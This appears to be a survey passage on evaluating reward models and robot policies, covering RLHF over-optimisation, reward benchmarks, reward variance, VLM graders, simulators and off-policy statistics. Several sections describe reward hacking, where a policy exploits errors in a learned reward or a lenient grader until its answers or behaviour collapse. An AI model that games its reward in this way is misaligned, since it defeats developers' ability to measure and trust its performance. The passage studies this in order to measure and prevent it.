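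Such rewards are possible, but training doesn't necessarily produce them. A test error can't rule them out, but we can't infer from this how often policies fail. Current errors are large enough for this to matter. *RoboReward* (2026) tests 22 vision-language models on scoring videos of robot attempts from 1 to 5. The best model had a mean absolute error of 0.665, about 17% of the scale's range. Accuracy varied a lot between robot datasets. For example, GPT-5's error was 0.811 overall but 0.310 on one dataset.

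According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a reward that correctly recognises a finished task may still be too sparse or jumpy to plan with. Many of the benchmarks it covers therefore also train policies on the learned reward and report their success rate and how much practice the policies needed.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Developers of language models also train policies on learned rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or other models compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model is the policy, and training maximises

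$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r̂(y) is the reward model's score for answer y and π_ref is the language model before this training. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from answers it would have given anyway. If training finds the exact optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/λ).

The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward only if λ is large enough. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answers to a question. The reward model correctly scores ordinary answers at 0.5 and good answers at 0.8, but it scores flawed answers, which deserve 0, at 1.

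| | KL | Good answers | Flawed answers | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.1 | 19% | 1% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.0 | 48% | 7% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| λ = 0.05 | 4.1 | 47% | 51% | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| λ = 0.02 | 6.9 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the original model's answers, this reward model has an average error of 0.001 and orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. Light optimisation against the learned reward improves the answers, but heavier optimisation ruins them while the learned reward keeps rising. This pattern is called over-optimisation, and exploiting errors in the learned reward is called reward hacking.

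To see whether optimizing a learned reward eventually makes answers worse, researchers score the answers with a second, better reward model, the "gold" reward, which stands in for human judgement. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found no rise and fall in gold reward under best-of-N sampling with N up to 256. This method draws N answers and keeps the one the learned reward model scores highest. Best-of-256 can move a model by a KL divergence of at most ln 256 − 255/256, or about 4.5 nats, from the original model. In the paper's pilot run of reinforcement learning, KL passed 4 nats before the first validation check. Infrequent checks during reinforcement learning can therefore miss the point at which the policy was best.

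The gold reward is also a proxy. Two gold models in the same study had a high correlation of 0.925 on a set of reference answers, but this doesn't show that they would still agree on answers that training has pushed towards a fault.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Training a language model with each reward model is expensive, so developers compare reward models on fixed sets of answers. *RewardBench* (2024), whose format later benchmarks followed, gives the reward model a prompt with a better and a worse answer and counts how often it scores the better one higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) later reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

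*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the RewardBench test, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. In most of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

They then compared benchmark scores with performance in two uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from the same language model, on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and performance was 0.87. For reinforcement learning, they used 17 reward models to train one language model, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse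 policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preferences.

That plateau held only when the reward model suited the policy. When the reward model started from a different language model, or its training prompts came from a different source, the trained policy did much worse, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues report each run's best intermediate checkpoint across several hyperparameter settings. Their results therefore show what a reward model can achieve with careful tuning, and may hide differences that would appear with less tuning.

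Best-of-N is easier to predict because the answers come from a fixed model and only how the reward model ranks them matters. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, and it changes which answers the reward model scores.

### A perfectly accurate reward can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how far apart a reward model's scores are. They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers the current policy is likely to give. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from, if it scores all the likely answers nearly the same and its scores differ widely only on answers the policy hardly ever writes.

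They prove that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on time is ten times larger. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, training can provably be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. Variance depends on the policy, so which of two reward models is better can differ between language models.

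Their experiments used a large reward model as the true reward. They trained five others to imitate it, varying how many of the training answers came from the policy itself, and built a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale. The table omits two of the five trained imitators.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
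|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83. Accuracy on other models' answers, which benchmarks measure, correlated at −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. Early in training, training on one of the imperfect rewards increased the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

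These correlations cover only six rewards, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Among the five trained rewards, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers give the same ranking, so the data can't show which of the two mattered. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between accuracy and improvement depends on which reward models are included. The results show more clearly that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading in practice, because the rewards that scored well there but badly on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

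High variance isn't enough either. In a further test with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance for every policy raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and training on it didn't raise the true reward the most.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out a justification before they choose between two answers. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two of them that had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks:

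| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

One study used Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B as reward models in separate training runs of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests.

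Their explanation is that a reward model can score the better answer higher because of a feature that merely accompanies quality. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model scores the kinder answer higher because it has bullet points. The benchmark counts this as correct, but a policy trained on the reward model can learn to write bullet points. This resembles the causal confusion of the driver who brakes when the dashboard light comes on.

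Comparing these two reward models can't show that their reasoning caused the collapse, because they also differ in size and training. The measure of wrong reasons also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote or compiled the reference justifications and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro scored best on this measure, as expected when a model compares answers with its own. Lai and colleagues do provide further evidence that the reasons matter, since reward models they trained to give matching reasons produced better policies than ones trained on verdicts alone.

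### The case for accuracy benchmarks

Malik and colleagues argue that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. Consistent with this, the reward models with poor scores in their experiments produced worse policies. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from their own language model and prompts, instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

Razin and colleagues also say accuracy is desirable. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, and in their experiments, policies trained on accurate rewards usually changed less to reach a given true reward. Their results on speed apply to short training runs. If training on an imperfect reward continues long enough, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

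Another reply is to improve the benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses "proxy gap" to mean the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. The paper reports that scores on its benchmark correlate better with results from both best-of-N and reinforcement learning than scores on other benchmarks do.

A judge's accuracy can also predict how good a policy it will train when the benchmark resembles the training task. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested judges that check an answer against a list of criteria. On fixed answers to science questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a small classifier attached to its internal features scored 0.835 on a measure of agreement with GPT-4o's labels. An 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts scored 0.609.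 When used as rewards, the smaller judge raised a policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643, and the larger one raised it to 0.594. The more accurate judge trained the better policy, but a large difference in accuracy led to only a small difference between the policies, and the comparison covers a single pair of judges.

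## Measuring task success in trials, simulators and logs

The most direct way for the engineer to find out how often her robot arm gets the ball into the basket is to run it repeatedly and count the successes.

### Deciding what counts before the first trial

Some attempts will be hard to classify. The ball may bounce out of the basket, or go in after 31 seconds when the limit is 30. If the engineer settles such cases as they come up, she may favour the policy she hopes will win, so she should write down the success criterion, the time limit and the starting positions beforehand.

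Cowling's ten fixed ball placements made the comparison fair, since no policy got easier ones, but the results apply only to those ten. The engineer could instead draw placements at random from the whole area where the arm will work and use the same list for every policy.

The person who grades the attempts should not know which policy is running. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) had people grade real and model-generated videos of a robot clearing a table. They showed all the videos at the same resolution and in random order, removed the source from the file names, and didn't tell the graders how many came from each source. The engineer could ask a colleague to load the policies under code names.

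It also helps to record how far each attempt got. For every object, Tseng and colleagues scored whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and put it in the right place. One checkpoint scored 95%, 61% and 13%, and another scored 88%, 69% and 31%. The second is clearly better at finishing, while the first fails to put most of the objects it lifts in the right place. Recording the type of failure, such as the arm that never starts, is just as useful.

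Some evaluators combine the stages into a partial score. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, gave 0 for no grasp, 0.25 if the object slipped, 0.5 for a good grasp, 0.75 if the robot then failed to release the object over its target, and 1 for the complete task. The average of these scores doesn't determine the success rate, as in the plug example, so evaluators should report both.

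### How much ten trials reveal

Suppose the arm succeeds in 7 of 10 trials. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true success rates. With p̂ for the observed rate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
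| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 210 of 300 | 65% to 75% |

Ten trials can show that a policy's success rate isn't very low, but not whether it is high enough for the policy to be used. Halving the width of the confidence interval for that rate takes about four times as many trials.

Comparing two policies takes even more, because chance affects both results. For true success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of trials per policy is

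$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equally good policies to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from an 80% one takes about 20 trials per policy, but distinguishing 70% from 80% takes about 290. For the engineer, those 580 rollouts of up to 30 seconds each could take nearly five hours, plus the time to put the ball back.

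Testing many checkpoints a few times each also tends to make the best one look better than it is. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60% and each gets ten trials, the highest score will be 83% on average, purely by luck. The engineer should therefore run new trials of the checkpoint she picks and report only those.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An ordinary significance test is invalid if the engineer runs 20 trials of each policy, checks the result, and adds 20 more whenever the difference isn't yet significant. Each check adds another chance of a significant result by luck. With five equally spaced checks, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

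*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that lets the evaluator check the results after every pair of trials. The evaluator first sets the maximum number of trials and the total risk of wrongly declaring a winner. With a maximum of 50 trials per policy and a risk of 5%, each new pair of trials may add 0.1 percentage points of risk. Before the first trial, a program calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each point, based on how likely equally good policies are to produce them. After each pair of trials, the evaluator looks up whether to declare a winner or continue.

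They applied the test to results from real robots:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy available | Trials per policy STEP used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late checkpoint | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | No verdict |
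| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No verdict |

For the towel, the test would have needed 31 fewer trials of each policy. The late checkpoint's held-out squared error was only 16% lower than the early one's, so the errors were a poor guide to the 36-point difference in success. For the two carrot comparisons, Snyder and colleagues estimate that telling the policies apart with confidence would take a maximum of about 500 trials per policy. The fixed-size formula gives 445 and 491, so stopping early doesn't remove the need for many trials when policies are similar.

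Choosing a large maximum adds few trials when the difference is big. For the towel task, raising the maximum from 50 to 500 increased the number of trials only from 19 to 23. STEP's advantage over earlier sequential tests is small for easy comparisons and larger for hard ones. Over three simulated tasks, it needed a total of 392 trials per policy, while the two other tests needed 554 and 578.

STEP handles only success or failure, not partial scores, and it assumes that trials are independent and conditions don't change between them. A sequential test also tends to stop when one policy has been lucky, so the difference measured at that point is usually too large. The engineer can trust the test's result about which policy is better, but she needs further trials to measure how much better it is.

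### Blind comparisons in seven universities

A policy meant to work anywhere needs testing in many places, but no laboratory can exactly reproduce another's table, lighting and objects. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) requires conditions to match only within each pair of runs being compared. An evaluator sets up any scene and task, and a server picks two policies at random without revealing which they are. The evaluator runs one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

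A statistical model turns the preferences into a ranking. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ and sets

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

A difference in strength of 1 therefore corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. This model ignores the task, even though a comparison reveals little when the task is trivial or impossible for both policies. Atreya and colleagues add hidden task types, each with its own difficulty, and let each policy be better at some types than others. They estimate all of these quantities from the preferences alone.

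Their evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons between seven policies. After each comparison they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for 4,284 rollouts in all, and ranked the policies by average progress score to get a reference ranking. The pairwise method came closer to this reference than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The reference favours the pairwise method, because it includes that method's rollouts and the conventional test used other tasks. Still, the result is good evidence that a fixed set of tasks can misrank policies meant for general use.

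Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. Preferences therefore add information to a success rate but can't replace it, since a policy can win every comparison and still fail most of its attempts. The engineer's policy handles only one table, so she doesn't need the network of laboratories, but she could copy the blind, back-to-back trials.

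### Letting a model grade the attempts

Watching hundreds of rollouts is tedious, so many researchers now use a vision-language model to judge whether each one succeeded. *RoboJev* (2026) is a typical grader. It receives the written instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last image from each other camera. The model scores the words "true" and "false", and a formula converts the two scores into a probability that the attempt succeeded.

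*FailBench* (2026) tests how reliable such graders are. They were reliable when a failure could be seen from which object had moved, but close to chance when success depended on whether two parts had made contact. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of successes and failures graded correctly, and guessing scores 0.50. Models trained specially to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones. Five of these specialized models could be compared directly with the models they were built from, and all five did worse.

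Graders often err toward passing failed attempts. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, reports that one grader passed 61 of 101 failed attempts. Another passed 26.1% of failures on a pick-and-place task. Rewriting its instructions reduced this to 0% on the same clips, but the grader then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

To see how this biases an estimate, let p be the true success rate, s the share of successes the grader passes and f the share of failures it passes. The success rate it reports is

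$$q = s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

The table applies this to two policies. Its figures for f and for the strict grader's s are based on the reported ones, but the 95% is invented.

| Grader | Successes passed | Failures passed | Reported for a 40% policy | Reported for an 80% policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 95% | 60% | 74% | 88% |
| Lenient | 95% | 26% | 54% | 81% |
| Strict | 69% | 0% | 28% | 55% |

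The very lenient grader makes a policy that fails most of the time look usable. It also shrinks the difference between the policies from 40 points to 14, so telling them apart takes about 120 trials of each policy instead of 20. More trials make the reported rate more precise but don't remove the grader's bias.

If the engineer knows s and f, she can undo the bias with p = (q − f)/(s − f). She could estimate them by grading a random sample of rollouts herself, but she has to do this separately for each policy, because policies fail in different ways. Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise stays still, which the grader nearly always marks as a failure (f = 5%). Policy B succeeds 45% of the time and otherwise drops the ball just beside the basket, which the grader usually passes (f = 60%). If s is 95% for both, the grader reports 59% success for A and 76% for B, so the worse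 policy gets the higher score.

Selecting or training policies with the grader makes such errors more likely to matter, because it favours policies whose failures the grader misses. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an experiment in which training a policy on a learned reward raised its success rate by 10.2 points, but also raised the rate at which it handled the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's success signal did not significantly increase wrong-object failures.

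Whether a ball is in a basket is one of the easier outcomes for the engineer to grade, if one of her cameras can see inside.

### Building a copy of the scene

A physics simulator can run thousands of attempts without anyone resetting the table, and the ball's position is always available. But it is difficult to make results in the simulator match those on the robot.

SIMPLER, the simulator that Li and colleagues presented in 2024 along with mean maximum rank violation, was an early success because its rankings of several policies matched their rankings in real trials. It tunes the simulated arm to move like the real one and pastes real photographs behind the simulated objects. A photograph is only right from one viewpoint, so the method doesn't work with a camera that moves with the gripper. Most recent general-purpose policies and the arm in Cowling's study use such a camera.

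Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, reconstruct the whole scene in three dimensions instead. The process has four steps:

1. Someone films the scene and the robot for a few minutes each.
2. A program represents them as a large number of small coloured discs (Gaussian splatting), which it can redraw from any angle, and extracts solid surfaces for the physics simulator.
3. A generative model turns photographs of each object into a three-dimensional one.
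4. The user arranges the parts and writes a rule for scoring attempts.

A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and about an hour in total.

Even so, the simulated results at first matched the real ones too poorly to rank policies. Tests that combined real motion with simulated images suggested the main cause was small visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects. Jain and colleagues therefore trained every policy a little further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. They then compared simulated and real scores in six scenes, with 50 simulated and 20 real rollouts per policy in each. The average Pearson correlation was 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. Simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with the policies' average progress scores in RoboArena.

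The paper lists only four policies, and with four points even a correlation of 0.9 could easily occur by chance. High correlations in all six scenes are more convincing than one alone. The extra training also complicates the results, because the simulator scores an altered copy of each policy, and too much extra training made the match worse.

Libero, an older simulation benchmark, predicted real performance much less accurately. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, although they ranged from poor to good on the real robot. Jain and colleagues also found that action error correlated poorly with real performance. They warn that simulators still handle soft objects and complicated contact badly, and they don't regard theirs as a replacement for real trials. The engineer would have most reason to worry about the grasp, because it depends on friction between the gripper and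 the ball, and PolaRiS uses default values for contact physics.

### Generating the scene as video

A video world model takes the current camera images and a block of commands and generates the images that should follow, without needing a physics simulation or three-dimensional object models. The policy receives those images and outputs its next commands, and the process repeats. People or a grader then judge the resulting video.

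Small errors in the images accumulate, much as a cloned policy's errors do. The video may also show things that couldn't happen, such as an object appearing in the gripper. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the open video model Ctrl-World often hallucinated while the robot handled objects, and it misranked policies.

Tseng and colleagues reduce this drift with a consistency check. They train one network both to generate images from commands and to infer commands from images. During a rollout, the network infers commands from the images it has generated. If the inferred commands differ too much from those the policy gave, the program stops the rollout. Turning this check off lowered the correlation with real results from 0.929 to 0.871.

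They tested seven checkpoints on clearing a table, four on the task in the model's training data and three on a version with the two destinations swapped. All values are for rollouts in which the policy reacted to the generated images:

| | Pearson correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | 0.984 | 0.022 |
| Swapped destinations | 0.870 | 0.171 |
| Both together | 0.929 | 0.119 |

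Each correlation pools success at following instructions, lifting and placing, so seven checkpoints give 21 points. Pooling raises the correlation because, for every checkpoint, following the instruction is easier than lifting, and lifting is easier than placing. We can calculate from the paper's table of real success rates that a predictor that gave every checkpoint the average score for each stage would have a correlation of 0.76. The video model clearly does better than that, but its 0.929 doesn't mean that it ranks checkpoints almost perfectly.

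When started from the same position, the generated rollouts also tended to fail in the same way as the real ones, and they matched the real failures more often than rollouts from three other video models did. This match is more useful to an engineer than a correlation because it could help her decide what to fix.

Training such a model takes a lot of data and computing power. Tseng and colleagues used 381 hours of recordings from one scene and 32 GPUs for about two days. The engineer's 200 demonstrations last about one hour in total. If all of them succeed, they also show hardly any dropped balls, so a model trained only on them would have little basis for generating one. A 20-second rollout takes about 30 seconds to generate on one GPU, so the model saves time mainly because many rollouts can run at once and nobody has to reset the table. Tseng and colleagues expect longer tasks to cause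 more drift.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A simulator that ranks policies well can still be wrong about how often each one succeeds. Badithela and colleagues correct this with paired trials. They run the policy in n real situations and in simulated copies of the same situations, then run many more simulations. With Y for the real score, f for the simulated one and N for the number of extra simulations, a simple version of their estimate is

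$$\hat\mu=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j}_{\text{extra simulations}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 extra simulations. In 60 situations tested both ways, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 63% in reality. The correction is −15 points, so the estimated real success rate is 65%. On average this estimate is right even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as the real situations are a random sample of the ones that matter.

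The correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 60 pairs. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)=2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

This is smaller than σ², the variance of the real scores, only when ρ is above 0.5. Below that, this estimate is less precise than the average of the 60 real trials alone, no matter how many simulations the engineer adds.

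Badithela and colleagues tested this with a real arm and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items:

| Policy and situations | Correlation of paired scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained to pick up a tomato | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, objects in four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, objects in the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

In the first row, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.160. Reaching that width without simulations would have taken about 80 real trials instead of 60.

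These correlations are across situations for a single policy, whereas those for PolaRiS and SC3-Eval show whether policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. The two kinds are not comparable, and a high correlation across situations is much harder to achieve. If a policy has a 70% chance of success wherever the ball lies, even a perfect simulator can't predict which attempts will fail, so it saves no trials. To reduce the noise, Badithela and colleagues average 20 simulations from slightly different positions around each real starting point.

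Running 20 fewer trials of 30 seconds each would save the engineer ten minutes, which hardly justifies building a simulator. The method makes more sense where each trial is slow or risky, or where a simulator already exists. She could also use the same formula with an automatic grader that scores every rollout, while she scores a random sample herself. Her score and the grader's would describe the same attempt, so they could well agree more closely than a simulation and a real trial do.

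### Estimating success from logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from logs of another policy's behaviour, with no new rollouts. The classic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged episodes that the new policy π would have been more likely to produce. If episode i earned a return Gᵢ under the expert π_E,

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_E(a_t|s_t)}$$

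The environment's own probabilities cancel, as they do in the derivation for log loss.

In a task with a single decision, the expert goes left 80% of the time and succeeds in half of those attempts, and goes right 20% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those. A new policy goes left 20% of the time, so left episodes get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and right episodes a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. From 100 expert episodes that match these rates, the estimate of the new policy's success rate is (80 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 20 × 4 × 0.9)/100 = 0.82. This equals its true success rate, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9.

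It works here because the logs include returns, the expert tries both actions, and there is only one decision. The engineer's demonstrations meet none of these conditions.

Off-policy evaluation relies on rewards in the logs, as Kim and colleagues point out. The engineer could label every demonstration as a success, but this can make the estimate too high if she deleted failed attempts while recording. Suppose the operator failed 20% of the time and she kept only the successes. A perfect copy of the operator has a weight of 1 for every episode, so the estimate is 100%, although the copy would succeed only 80% of the time.

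If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the logs contain no data on any other action. Consider a learner that picks the expert's action with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps. Every logged episode has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, so if the expert always succeeds, the estimated success rate is 37%. Like the log-loss bound, this estimate counts only the episodes where the learner copies the expert at every step, and the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 100%. With continuous commands, a deterministic learner with even a tiny constant error gives every logged episode a weight of zero, so the estimate is 0% however well the learner performs.

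An expert who varies avoids this problem, but the weights then become extremely uneven. The number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative as n weighted ones is roughly

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb E[w^2]}$$

Suppose the expert chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step and the learner chooses the first one 61% of the time. The average squared ratio for one step is (0.61² + 0.39²)/0.5, or about 1.05. Over 100 steps this grows to 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, so 200 demonstrations are worth only one or two. Over the arm's 535 frames, the factor is about 200 billion. With six decisions per attempt, the same ratio would give a factor of only 1.3, but the expert's and learner's probabilities differ far more for whole blocks of commands. The engineer also doesn't know how likely the operator was to choose each command, and would have to estimate those probabilities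 from the same recordings.

Another approach is to train a network to predict the total future reward of taking an action and then following the new policy. This avoids multiplying weights, but it still needs logged rewards, and the network's predictions for actions that nobody took are guesses.

Logs from the engineer's own trials would suit these methods better, because they include failures and success labels. If the policy chose its commands at random from known probabilities, she could use the logs to estimate the success of a slightly different policy. To evaluate a policy that behaves very differently, she would have to run new trials on the arm.
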